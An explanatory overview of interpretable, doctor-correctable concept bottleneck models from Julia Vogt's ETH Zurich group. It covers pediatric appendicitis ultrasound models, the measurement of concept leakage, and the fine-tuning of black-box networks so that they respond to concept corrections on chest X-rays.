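# Interpretable and Intervenable Models from Julia Vogt's Group at ETH Zurich

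## The group and the idea of a model that users can correct

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts concepts, which are attributes a person can recognise in the input, such as a bone spur in an x-ray or a yellow crown on a bird. It then computes its answer from those concepts alone. A user who disagrees with a predicted concept can change it, and the model recomputes the answer. Julia Vogt's Medical Data Science group at ETH Zurich has spent several years adapting this idea to medical data, where the lists of concepts are incomplete and doctors make the corrections.

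Vogt says the group's ultimate goal is better diagnosis and treatment for patients, and she counts transparent models among her main areas of work (University of Zurich, *Prof. Dr. Julia Vogt*). She rose from tenure-track assistant professor to associate professor of computer science in September 2025 (ETH Board, *19 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL*, 2025). Three doctoral researchers have worked with her on correctable models. Ričards Marcinkevičs set out the early part of the work in his doctoral thesis, *Explore, Support, and Interact* (2024). Sonia Laguna lists Vogt and Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute as her supervisors on her web page, *Sonia Laguna*. Moritz Vandenhirtz names Vogt and Bjoern Menze as his in *Moritz Vandenhirtz*, and his CV dates the doctorate from 2022 to 2026. The group has a European grant for transparent machine learning in medicine until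 2027, and it belongs to two Swiss national initiatives, on cancer and on brain health, that began in 2026.

### How the model works

The modern form of the design comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). Versions from around 2009 also predicted concepts first, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate, and many researchers concluded that using readable concepts made models less accurate. Koh and colleagues wanted to know whether that was still true.

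The input x might be a knee x-ray, and c is the true values of k concepts that a radiologist has marked on it. A network h predicts the concepts from the x-ray, ĉ = h(x), and a second, usually much smaller function g predicts the answer from those concepts, ŷ = g(ĉ). The concept layer is called a bottleneck because g receives only its k numbers and has no other access to the x-ray. Every training example must include the input, the concept labels and the answer, but the trained model needs only the input.

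There are three ways to train the two parts, and the choice turns out to matter a good deal for correction.

In independent training, h learns to predict concepts from images while g learns, separately, to predict the answer from the true concepts. The two parts meet only when the model goes into use, at which point g has to work with predictions it never saw in training. Sequential training fixes this by finishing h first and then fitting g to the concepts that h predicts, mistakes included. Joint training fits both parts at once, by minimising

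L_Y(g(h(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_C(hⱼ(x), cⱼ),

summed over the training examples. Here L_Y is the loss on the answer, L_C the loss on each concept, and λ a number that sets how much the concepts count. As λ shrinks towards zero the concepts stop mattering and the model becomes a black box, meaning a network that predicts the answer directly. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches the sequential kind.

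Koh and colleagues compared the variants on two tasks. One was grading knee arthritis on a four-step scale, with 36,369 data points and ten clinical concepts such as joint space narrowing. The other was identifying birds from 200 species in 11,788 photographs, with 112 yes-or-no attributes.

| Training | What g learns from | Knee grading error (root mean square) | Bird species error |
|---|---|---|---|
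| Independent | True concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Predictions of a finished h | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | Predictions of h while h is still learning | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Black box | No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, the only medical one of the two. It lowered it on the bird task, though joint training recovered most of the loss. The trade-off between accuracy and readable concepts therefore depends on the task.

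### What happens when a user corrects a concept

Koh and colleagues illustrate correction with a radiologist who notices that the model has mistaken an image artifact for a bone spur. In the list of predicted concepts ĉ, she sets the entry for bone spurs to "none" and leaves the other nine entries as h predicted them. The model then applies g to the edited list c′ and returns a new grade ŷ′ = g(c′), presumably a milder one. Replacing predicted concept values and then recomputing the answer is called an intervention.

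An intervention applies to one patient and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model will falsely detect a bone spur in the next patient with a similar artifact. Concepts that usually accompany bone spurs also keep their old values, even when the correction makes them less plausible. The group developed its later probabilistic models largely to address this problem. An intervention also doesn't show what would happen if a surgeon removed a real bone spur. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling entry could still improve the predicted grade, because the prediction relies only on the correlation.

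*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) distinguishes interventions that set a concept to its true value, to correct a mistake, from those that set it to a chosen constant, to see how the answer changes. Users seem to do both. In the user studies of *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts' interventions split almost evenly between correcting errors and adjusting features, while lay people who worked with an accurate model mostly made adjustments. Both groups intervened less over time, and the study leaves open whether they had learned how the model behaved or the novelty had worn off.

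### Why correct a finding when one could overrule the answer

A doctor who thinks the model is wrong can ignore it and write down her own diagnosis, but she has to know the right diagnosis to do that well. She only has to know what is in the picture to correct a concept, which is often easier. Most people, for example, can say what colour a bird's wing is without being able to name the species.

In medicine, there is another reason to correct a finding rather than the diagnosis. The function g, which maps findings to a diagnosis, may be nonlinear. For example, a finding might matter a lot when a second one is present and hardly at all when it is absent. A model trained on thousands of patients may have learned combinations of this kind that no doctor knows. A doctor who overrules the diagnosis discards that knowledge along with the mistake, but if she corrects the finding she can see is wrong,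 the model still uses what it learned to weigh the findings.

The strength of this argument depends on the disease. It is rather weak for knee arthritis, because radiologists already use the ten concepts to assign the grade, so a radiologist who has corrected the list could more or less work out the grade herself. The argument is stronger for appendicitis in children. According to Marcinkevičs, the diagnosis rests on a combination of clinical, laboratory and imaging results, and research has not yet found a practically useful biomarker that detects the disease early. The group built its first clinical model of this type for this condition.

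One difficulty with this argument is that a doctor who does not know how findings combine into a diagnosis cannot easily tell whether g combines them properly after her correction. She has to trust that a true finding leads to a better answer, which is usually the case but not for every model.

### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards

Doctors are being offered neural networks whose workings they cannot follow, and concept bottlenecks are one response to this problem. Marcinkevičs adopts computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between interpretable models, which are designed to be understandable, and explanation methods, which are used to try to explain the predictions of a black box that is already trained. One such method highlights the pixels that most affected the output.

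Explaining a model after it has been trained is practical when a hospital has bought a proprietary model, or when nobody thought about interpretability until retraining had become too expensive. But the explanation is separate from the model and can describe it inaccurately. Marcinkevičs cites Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who argue that such explanations often misrepresent the model and do not necessarily help a clinician judge whether a prediction is sensible. He thinks this concern is justified, but also that the field has more to offer than the much-criticised heat maps.

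A concept bottleneck mostly removes this worry, because g computes the answer from the same concept values the doctor reads. But the network h, which maps pixels to concepts, is as opaque as any other deep network, so the doctor can see that the model predicted a bone spur but not what in the image led to it. She can still check the image for a bone spur herself, and that may be enough for her to correct the prediction.

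A compromise between the two approaches is to leave the black box unchanged and train a small model, called a probe, to predict concepts from the black box's activations, the numbers it computes at an intermediate layer. When Koh and colleagues tried this with linear probes, the average concept error on the birds was about 9%, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. They also doubted that even an accurate probe would let anyone correct the network, because it is unclear how to alter the activations to change only one concept. Vogt's group later worked on that problem.

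### Measuring whether corrections help

The standard way to test a correctable model is to correct more and more of its concepts and plot its performance against the number corrected. The left end of this intervention curve shows the model's performance without corrections, and the right end shows its performance with every concept corrected. A busy clinician benefits most from a model whose curve improves steeply at the start, because they will check only a few findings per patient.

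On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues found that correcting just two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model was slightly worse than the others with no corrections but better once all ten concepts were corrected, as one would expect, since its g had been trained on true concepts. Corrections also helped less when g was a linear function than when it was a small nonlinear network, even though the two did about equally well without corrections. Koh and colleagues had no explanation for this. These results suggest that a model's accuracy before correction is a poor guide to how much correction will help it.

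In these experiments, a program rather than a radiologist made the corrections, copying the true values from the dataset's labels, as in most work of this kind. For the birds, Koh and colleagues call their results optimistic because they assume experts who never misidentify a concept. For the knees, they suggest that a radiologist and a model together might beat either alone, but add that showing this would take careful human studies. An intervention curve is best read as an estimate of what correction could achieve with a reliable corrector.

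For yes-or-no diagnoses, the vertical axis often shows AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPR reflects what share of the patients the model flags are actually sick, across all possible cutoffs. Its chance level is the share of all patients who are sick, so 0.3 would be poor if a third of the patients were sick but respectable if one in fifty were.

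### Costly labels, missing concepts and leakage

Most of the group's later work responds to three difficulties with the basic model. The most obvious is the cost of labeling every concept on every training example, which in medicine requires a specialist. Good concepts can partly offset this cost by reducing the amount of training data needed. On the knee data, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the examples matched a black box trained on all of them. Koh and colleagues point out that adding annotations may also cost less than adding patients if a doctor has to look at the images anyway. This doesn't much help a hospital that has a large archive but no concept labels.

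The list of concepts is also often incomplete. A bottleneck model predicts the answer only from its concepts, so it loses any relevant information in the image that they don't capture. According to Marcinkevičs, lists fall short because nobody knows all the relevant findings, annotation is expensive, and some findings would require an invasive procedure to establish. A direct path from the image to the answer could supply the missing information, but Koh and colleagues note that this path may carry its own version of a concept the doctor has just corrected, so that her correction only partly takes effect.

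Leakage, the subtlest of the three, occurs when predicted concept values carry information about the answer beyond the concepts' stated meaning. Suppose a model's only concept is "bone spur", but the severity of the disease also depends on whether the joint is narrowed. Two patients both have bone spurs, but only the first has a narrowed joint. Training h and g together rewards anything that improves the answer, so h may learn to output 0.95 for the first patient and 0.75 for the second, and g may learn to predict severe disease when the value is above 0.9. Both values look like a confident "yes" to bone spurs, which is correct, but the difference between them also encodes whether the joint is narrowed.

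A radiologist then looks at the second patient, agrees that there is a bone spur, and sets the value to 1. This value is correct, but it makes the model switch to "severe", which is a worse answer than before.

This can happen because the concepts in the example are soft, meaning they reach g as probabilities or raw scores. Hard concepts reach g as 0 or 1, which leaves much less room for such a code, but the model loses any useful information in the decimals, and its accuracy without corrections tends to fall. Independent training also helps, because g is trained only on true zeros and ones and so cannot learn a special meaning for a value like 0.75.

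Koh and colleagues do not use the word leakage, but one of their results looks a lot like it. They trained a joint knee model with λ at only 0.01, so the answer counted for far more than the concepts. Replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true ones then slightly increased the error, which they attributed to the predicted concepts having drifted away from the true ones. Drift of that size should at least be detectable as poor concept accuracy. But concept accuracy would be perfect in the two-patient example, which is why the group later looked for ways to measure leakage directly.

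## Diagnosing appendicitis in children with an incomplete list of findings

Appendicitis is one of the most common reasons for abdominal surgery in children, and doctors can mistakenly remove a healthy appendix or miss an inflamed one that then perforates. Ultrasound is usually the first scan because it is cheap and uses no radiation. Earlier predictive models relied on laboratory values, findings that doctors entered, or CT scans. In *Interpretable and intervenable ultrasonography-based machine learning models for pediatric appendicitis*, Marcinkevičs, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues (2024) built the first models that use a child's ultrasound images directly. They worked with surgeons at the St. Hedwig children's hospital in Regensburg, Germany.

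### The patients and the nine findings

The data cover 579 patients aged 18 or under who entered the hospital with suspected appendicitis between 2016 and 2021. Each patient has 1 to 15 ultrasound images, 1,709 in all. The models predict three yes-or-no targets: whether the child had appendicitis (diagnosis, 383 cases), whether a senior surgeon chose to operate (management, 234 cases), and whether the disease had led to an abscess, gangrene or perforation (severity, 97 cases).

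The concepts are nine findings that doctors had recorded before any operation and that a physician confirmed are detectable on ultrasound.

| Finding | What it means | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Visible appendix | The examiner could find the appendix | 76% |
| Free fluid | Fluid in the abdomen outside the organs | 43% |
| Tissue reaction | Signs of inflammation around the appendix | 33% |
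| Pathological lymph nodes | Enlarged, inflamed nodes in the abdomen | 21% |
| Meteorism | Gas build-up in the intestine | 15% |
| Irregular appendix layers | The layers of the appendix wall look disturbed | 14% |
| Target sign | In cross-section, the appendix shows a fluid-filled centre inside rings | 13% |
| Thickened bowel wall | Swelling of the intestinal wall | 8% |
| Coprostasis | Impacted stool in the colon | 6% |

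Pathologists could confirm the diagnosis only in the children who had surgery. Each of the other 345 was labeled as having appendicitis if the appendix measured at least 6 mm across and the child scored at least 4 on either of two standard checklists, the Alvarado score or the Pediatric Appendicitis Score. The software that prepares the images discards their scale, so the models cannot measure the appendix, even though its width helped determine the label for most of the children.

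The concept labels also have gaps. Where a doctor had recorded nothing about a finding, the team entered "no". *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* (Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, overlapping group of 430 Regensburg patients. Among those with any entry for meteorism (gas in the bowel), 73% had it, compared with 15% of the 579 patients when blanks count as "no". The two groups differ somewhat, but many of the "no" labels are probably blanks. A model that detects gas will look wrong if the doctor saw it but didn't record it.

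### Combining several images

No single image shows all nine findings, so an ordinary concept bottleneck, which takes one image, fits this problem badly. The group's multiview concept bottleneck model accepts any number of images x₁, …, x_V of one patient and processes them in four steps:

aᵥ = e(xᵥ) for each image, m = r(a₁, …, a_V), ĉ = s(m), ŷ = g(ĉ).

The encoder e turns each image into a list of 512 numbers. It is a standard image network already trained on ordinary photographs, and the same copy handles every image, which helps when there are few patients. The fusion function r merges the lists from all the images into one. It can average them, or it can be an LSTM, a network that processes the images in the order the doctors took them and keeps a running summary. A small network s predicts the nine findings from the merged list, and an even smaller one, g, predicts the answer from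 the findings. Together, e, r and s replace h from the basic model, and a doctor can correct the predicted findings ĉ as before.

### Unnamed features for what the findings miss

Nine findings are unlikely to capture everything in the images that bears on the diagnosis, so the semi-supervised version of the model has a second branch, with its own encoder and fusion step, that produces five extra numbers z. These numbers have no labels or names, and the branch learns whatever helps g predict the answer, ŷ = g(ĉ, z).

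As with any path around the concepts, z may learn its own copy of a named finding, which a doctor's correction would leave untouched. To discourage this, the group trains an opponent, or adversary: a network a that tries to guess the predicted findings from z. The second branch and g minimise the following quantity while the adversary maximises it:

Σ L_Y(g(ĉ, z), y) − λ · Σ L_C(a(z), ĉ).

The adversary can raise this quantity only by predicting the named findings more accurately, which lowers its loss L_C. Training pushes the second branch to make those predictions worse, and so to drop any information that reveals the findings. The weight λ sets how much this matters compared with predicting the answer. The group first trains the concept branch and freezes it, then alternates between training the second branch and the adversary, and finally refits g from scratch.

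Marcinkevičs and colleagues tested the penalty on animal photographs, giving the model only 10 of 85 attributes as named concepts. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 lowered the AUROC without corrections from 0.96 to 0.93. But with the penalty, accuracy rose faster as a program corrected concepts, and once the program had corrected most of them, the model without the penalty performed worst. They didn't repeat this comparison on the appendicitis data, where they set λ to 0.01.

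### How accurate the models are

The table gives AUROC and then AUPR for each target, averaged over ten training runs. In this table, all the models that take several images use the LSTM.

| Model | Diagnosis | Management | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 / 0.75 | 0.50 / 0.47 | 0.50 / 0.23 |
| Black box, one image | 0.70 / 0.88 | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.52 |
| Black box, several images | 0.76 / 0.91 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.74 / 0.58 |
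| Concept bottleneck, one image | 0.64 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.66 / 0.41 |
| Multiview concept bottleneck | 0.73 / 0.89 | 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.70 / 0.48 |
| Semi-supervised multiview | 0.80 / 0.92 | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.78 / 0.58 |

Using several images improved diagnosis, and so did the unnamed features. The semi-supervised model did at least as well as the black-box models, so using readable findings did not reduce accuracy on this task. The AUPR of 0.92 is less impressive than it sounds, since chance is 0.75. The test set held only a tenth of the patients, or about 58 children, of whom about 15 did not have appendicitis, so a gap of 0.04 between two models means little.

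The plain multiview model was barely better than chance at predicting management. Marcinkevičs and colleagues point out that the findings are diagnostic, and that the best known predictor of surgery is guarding, a tensing of the abdominal muscles that a doctor feels by hand. Results for severity varied too much between training runs to rank the models.

All but one of the findings were harder to predict than the diagnosis. The semi-supervised model's AUROC was 0.85 for whether the appendix was visible, 0.73 for meteorism, 0.71 for the target sign, and between 0.66 and 0.69 for lymph nodes, tissue reaction, irregular layers and coprostasis. Its predictions were close to chance for free fluid (0.58) and no better than chance for a thickened bowel wall (0.45). A doctor using this model can expect to find mistakes in the list of predicted findings quite often.

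The LSTM also depends on the order of the images. When the group shuffled each patient's images, the semi-supervised model's AUROC for diagnosis fell from 0.80 to 0.72. The version that averages images is unaffected by their order and was just as good at diagnosis, but it was much worse at predicting whether the appendix was visible (0.62).

None of these models could work without human oversight. At a cutoff that caught 95% of appendicitis cases, the semi-supervised model also flagged 84% of the children who did not have appendicitis.

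### What correcting the findings achieves

As in the knee experiments, a program made the corrections by copying the recorded findings into the model. For diagnosis, AUROC and AUPR rose steadily with the number of corrections, to about 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. The semi-supervised model gained only slightly, because it started higher. For management, the one-image concept bottleneck overtook both multiview models after corrections. For severity, the corrections made no visible difference.

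The unnamed features raise accuracy when nobody corrects the model's entries, so they seem mostly to substitute for a doctor's corrections. But they are also five inputs that a doctor cannot read or correct, and Marcinkevičs and colleagues concede that interpreting them is not trivial. The plain model is more transparent. However, a doctor who corrects all nine of its entries has read the scan herself, and a small formula then computes the answer from her findings without using the images. The image network therefore saves her work only if she can leave most of its entries uncorrected.

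The group has put the plain model (AUROC 0.73), not the semi-supervised one (0.80), online as a free demonstration. A user uploads a child's ultrasound images, which have to be in chronological order because the model uses the LSTM. The user then sees a probability for each finding, next to charts of the values the model predicted for training patients with and without appendicitis, and can set any finding to 0 or 1 and recompute the diagnosis. The group describes the demonstration as a research prototype for education and warns against using it for clinical decisions.

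### Whether the results would hold in another hospital

All the patients came from one hospital, and Marcinkevičs and colleagues say the models need testing on other ultrasound machines and in other centres and countries. The closest test so far is their 2025 study, in which they tested the group's older models at a hospital in Düsseldorf. Those models use typed-in clinical, laboratory and ultrasound data, so the study doesn't test the concept models, but it gives some idea of how they might perform at a new hospital.

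The best of the older models diagnosed appendicitis with an AUROC of 0.96 in Regensburg and 0.85 on 301 Düsseldorf patients. Retraining with most of the Düsseldorf data raised the Düsseldorf figure only to 0.87. The 0.96 is probably inflated, since the inputs included the appendix width and the checklist scores that define the label for children who had no surgery. Surgeons operated on 81% of the Düsseldorf patients and 38% of the Regensburg ones, and examiners could see the appendix in 24% of Düsseldorf cases and 65% of Regensburg ones. The ultrasound models predict the appendix's visibility better than any other finding, so a shift like that could make them much less accurate.

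Such weaknesses are common in this field. Bašković and Pogorelić (2026), in *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, single out the Regensburg work as notable, but find that researchers studying childhood appendicitis still rely on small samples from single hospitals and seldom check whether predicted probabilities match real frequencies. They also cite a study in which the two standard checklists reached about 0.74 and 0.73, and neither improved on the judgement of an experienced surgeon. Those figures can't be compared directly with 0.80 because the patients were different.

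### Measuring leakage

An incomplete list of findings also makes leakage more likely, where predicted concept values carry extra information about the diagnosis. The model in the online tool is less prone to this than a jointly trained one, because its concept network was trained only to predict findings, not the diagnosis. Leakage could still happen by accident if, for instance, the predicted probability of tissue reaction were higher when the inflammation is worse and g learned to use that.

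Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, a paper from Vogt's group, define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ give about the answer y once the true concepts c are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

H is entropy, which measures how uncertain the answer remains. If half of the patients in the earlier example, who all have bone spurs, have severe disease, then knowing the true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin flip. If a predicted value of 0.95 always means "severe" and 0.75 always means "mild", also knowing that value leaves no uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit.

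Nobody can compute these entropies exactly for real data, so Makonnen and colleagues estimate them with two classifiers. The first predicts the answer from the true concepts, and the second predicts it from the true and predicted concepts together. The estimated leakage is the first classifier's loss minus the second's. They tested this on artificial data, where they controlled how much extra information went into the "predicted" concepts. In nearly all settings, the estimate fell as they reduced that information. In a preliminary test on bottlenecks that were actually trained jointly, again with artificial data, the estimate also fell as the training put more weight on the concepts. This fits the drift that Koh and colleagues saw when they gave the concepts very little weight.

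The accuracy of the estimate depends on the classifiers. The estimate was sometimes negative, which is impossible for true leakage because extra information cannot make the answer more uncertain. This is probably because the second classifier has more inputs and, with little data, does worse than the first. Random forests often gave negative values that barely changed with the true amount of leakage, while XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, was the most reliable. The estimates were also less stable on small datasets, and the smallest one tested, with 500 examples, is about the size of the appendicitis data.

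*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes two scores for each concept, one for the extra information it carries about the answer and one for what it carries about the other concepts. Scoring each concept individually would be more useful to a developer who wants to know which finding to distrust.

### When a correct correction makes the answer worse

A leakage score doesn't measure whether the leakage is harmful. The appendicitis model has unnamed features so that they can carry information the findings lack. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga argued in 2026 that leakage can be benign under two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that z captures everything in the image that bears on the answer and is missing from the true concepts. Makonnen and colleagues measure almost the same quantity, with ĉ in place of z, but here it should be as large as possible. The second, localisation,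 is that information about a named concept stays in that concept's own entry, which is roughly what the adversary in the appendicitis model is meant to achieve.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that these conditions do not rule out harmful corrections, meaning those that raise the model's average loss while z stays fixed. They construct cases in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds to within any chosen margin, yet correcting a concept raises the average loss by an arbitrarily large amount.

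During training, g learns from ĉ and z as they occur together, including any mistakes. Suppose the concept branch tends to miss tissue reaction in blurry scans, and one unnamed feature correlates with blur. Then g may learn that "no reaction" in a blurry scan often means appendicitis. When a doctor correctly changes the entry to "yes", g receives a combination that was rare in training, and it could predict either appendicitis or no appendicitis. The adversarial penalty should make such pairings less common, but the published appendicitis results can't show whether it does, because they report medians over random sets of corrections.

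Doctors will rarely check every finding, so the partly corrected list is the case that matters most. Verghese and colleagues trained models of this type on bird photographs with 50 named concepts and followed 512 random orders of correction. One existing remedy is to train the model to do well when all its concepts are correct. This removed the average harm at the end of the sequence, but 91% of the sequences still passed through a point at which the model was worse off than with no corrections. They then added a penalty for every single correction that raises the loss,

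max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it),

and the share fell to 51%, with accuracy still at about 78%. A sequence counts as harmful even if the loss rises only a little, and most of these rises were small, so the percentages sound more alarming than the damage they describe. More worrying for medicine is that harm grew as the list of concepts became less complete. The semi-supervised appendicitis model was built for an incomplete list, and its training included neither remedy.

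### Whether people decide better with such a model

All these tests assume that whoever corrects the concepts enters their true values. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) studied what people do, using 705 participants recruited online. Roughly half sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and the rest told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items with no help, the model's answer alone, the answer with its six concepts, or the answer with concepts that the person could change. The model was right on eight of the ten items.

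| Help | Emails, correct | Sparrows, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With emails, people did better with any help from the model than with none, but overall they did not do significantly better when they saw the concepts as well as the answer. The concepts did help when the model was wrong, as people who could see but not edit them got 68% of those emails right, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. With sparrows, only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help.

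The case for editing in particular is weaker. About a third of those who could change a concept never did. Sparrow participants who changed concepts had an accuracy of 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone, but they may simply have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the whole difference, because leaving out the inactive participants made no difference for emails. Participants did at least edit sensibly in the sparrow task, changing 33% of the wrong concepts and only 5% of the right ones.

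Bogani and colleagues conclude that these models help most when the task feels hard, the concepts are easy to recognise and people use the controls. Appendicitis meets the first condition. The second is doubtful, since what an ultrasound shows depends partly on who performs it, and a reaction in the tissue around an appendix is harder to judge than a sparrow's striped chest. People may also use the controls less if the list is often wrong. In both studies, people who had edited concepts rated the model lower relative to a novice human than people who saw only its answer did, and the appendicitis model gets several findings wrong far more often than a doctor would tolerate.

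The participants also weren't doctors. Bogani and colleagues note that an earlier study with dermatology experts had no group without help and no group that saw only the model's answer, so it can't separate the effect of editing from the effect of having a model at all. A useful experiment for the appendicitis tool would give doctors the same four kinds of help on real scans and test whether the fourth leads to better diagnoses than the second.

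## Correcting a black-box network that is already trained

A probe can predict concepts from a black box's activations, but as Koh and colleagues pointed out, it does not show how to change the activations so that only one concept changes. Without a way to do that, nobody can correct the network or test whether it uses the concept.

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to make such changes to a trained black-box network. The method needs concept labels only for a small validation set. It works on any neural network whose activations the user can read and overwrite, which excludes commercial products that return only a final answer.

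### Editing the activations

The method splits the black box at an intermediate layer. The part before the split, h, computes the activations z = h(x), and the part after it, g, computes the answer ŷ = g(z). This structure resembles a concept bottleneck, except that the individual activations in z are not assigned to named concepts.

The first step is to train a probe q on the validation set to predict the concepts from z. In the second step, the user supplies a list of concept values c′, and the method searches for new activations z′ that minimise

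λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′).

L is the concept loss, so the first term is small when the probe's predictions from z′ match the user's list. The second term is the distance between the new and old activations, and λ sets the weight of the match relative to this distance. The third step is to feed z′ to the rest of the network, which returns the updated answer g(z′). A graphics processor can do all this for a batch of images within seconds.

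The list c′ contains the user's values for the findings she has checked and the probe's own predictions for the rest. This partly solves the problem Koh and colleagues raised, because an edit that corrects pneumonia but also shifts the probe's prediction for fractures is penalized more than one that leaves fractures alone. However, this protection only covers information the probe uses. The network may also encode pneumonia in parts of its activations that the probe doesn't use, and the edit would leave those parts unchanged.

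### An example small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a network has two activations, and for one patient z = (−1, 2). The probe's prediction is simply the first activation, −1, and a doctor wants it to be 1. With λ = 3 and squared differences for both terms, the method minimises

3(z₁′ − 1)² + (z₁′ + 1)² + (z₂′ − 2)².

The second activation appears only in the last term, so it stays at 2. Setting the derivative with respect to the first activation to zero gives 3(z₁′ − 1) + (z₁′ + 1) = 0, so z₁′ = 0.5 and z′ = (0.5, 2). The edit moves the first activation three quarters of the way to the doctor's value, and a larger λ would move it further.

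If the rest of the network computes the logit 2z₁ + 0.5z₂, the edit raises the logit from −1 to 2 and the predicted probability of disease from 0.27 to 0.88. If it computes 0.5z₂ instead, the probability is 0.73 both before and after the edit. The probe predicts the concept equally well in both cases, but in the second the network doesn't use z₁, the activation that the probe reads. Correction can therefore show whether the network uses the information in its activations, which a probe alone cannot show.

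### Measuring and improving the response to corrections

Laguna and colleagues call their measure of this response intervenability. It is the expected loss before an intervention minus the expected loss after it:

E[L(g(h(x)), y) − L(g(z′), y)].

The average is over patients and the corrections a user might make. For an ordinary concept bottleneck, g(ĉ) and g(c′) replace g(h(x)) and g(z′). If the patient in the example has the disease and L is cross-entropy, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the predicted probability. The correction lowers it from 1.313 to 0.127, so intervenability is about 1.19. For the network that uses only z₂, intervenability is zero.

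A high score does not mean that a model is accurate. Before any correction, the network with zero intervenability gives this patient's true diagnosis a probability of 0.73, while the responsive one gives it only 0.27. A model can earn a high score partly by starting from a bad prediction. Laguna and colleagues warn that maximising intervenability alone may reduce accuracy, so they fine-tune the network to minimise a weighted sum of the two losses:

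(1 − β) · L(g(h(x)), y) + β · L(g(z′), y).

In their experiments they set β to 1, which leaves only the loss after correction, and they adjust only g. For each training image, they correct a random half of the concepts, edit the activations to match, and update g to predict the answer better from the edited activations. If h changed too, the activations would shift and the probe would need retraining at every step. Leaving h unchanged also keeps other models built on the same activations working. In most of the image networks they tested, g is only the last two layers.

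### Artificial data and photographs

Laguna and colleagues compared their method with a jointly trained concept bottleneck and a post hoc concept bottleneck model, a design that Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou proposed in 2023. A post hoc model keeps the black box's h but replaces g with a new predictor that receives only the probe's predicted concepts.

The first tests used 50,000 artificial examples with 30 yes-or-no concepts. When these concepts fully determined the answer, corrections helped the original black box, but they helped the concept bottleneck much more. Fine-tuning the black box largely closed this gap. In a harder version, the answer also depended on 90 unlabeled concepts. There, the black box was more accurate than the concept bottleneck, and fine-tuning kept that advantage while making corrections more effective. Corrections made the post hoc model worse, possibly because of leakage.

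Fine-tuning still worked with 0.5% of the original validation set, or about 50 examples. The post hoc model and a concept bottleneck lost much more of their response to corrections when trained on equally small samples. This is the best evidence that the method saves labeling work, but each artificial concept was conveniently present in half the examples, and real findings can be far rarer. In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), software found fractures in 1.7% of hospital reports, so a sample of 50 chest X-rays would contain about one with a fracture.

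The results on photographs were mostly favourable. On 37,322 pictures of animals with 85 attributes, the fine-tuned network gained more from corrections than the concept bottlenecks did, although every model was already close to perfect. On the bird photographs, fine-tuning made corrections more effective but visibly lowered accuracy without them. Laguna and colleagues put this down to a poor match between the bird attributes and what the black box had learned. Corrections slightly reduced the original network's AUROC on the animals when they measured distance by comparing the directions of the activations instead of their positions.

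They also tried the method without human labels on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of everyday images. The language model GPT-3 supplied the concepts, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, supplied the labels. The black box used part of Stable Diffusion, an image generator too large for the group to retrain as a concept bottleneck. Fine-tuning again gave the best response to corrections. But each correction here replaced the probe's prediction with CLIP's label, so the tests show that the network can use CLIP's labels, which may differ from a person's.

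### Chest X-rays

The medical tests used chest X-rays from two American hospitals. For the main test, Laguna and colleagues took 54,276 images from the MIMIC-CXR database in Boston, keeping one per patient and dropping those with uncertain labels. The 13 concepts were 12 abnormalities, such as pneumonia, fracture and an enlarged heart, and the presence of support devices such as pacemakers. The target was the database's label "No Finding". This set-up follows *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022), which describes the task as predicting whether an X-ray is normal or abnormal. A tenth of the images, about 5,400, was the validation set, used for training the probe and fine-tuning.

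The table gives each model's performance without corrections, averaged over ten training runs, followed by the effect of corrections. In the "appended concepts" model, g receives the concept values as well as the activations.

| Model | AUROC | AUPR | Effect of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.789 | 0.706 | No improvement |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.765 | 0.699 | Less improvement than after fine-tuning |
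| Post hoc concept bottleneck | 0.801 | 0.727 | Slight improvement, none, or harm |
| Black box with appended concepts | 0.773 | 0.665 | Ineffective or harmful |
| Black box fine-tuned for intervenability | 0.808 | 0.733 | Clear improvement |

The original black box did not respond to corrections, so the editing procedure did not work here without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network was the most accurate before any correction and gained more from corrections than the concept bottleneck, which was trained with concept labels for the whole training set.

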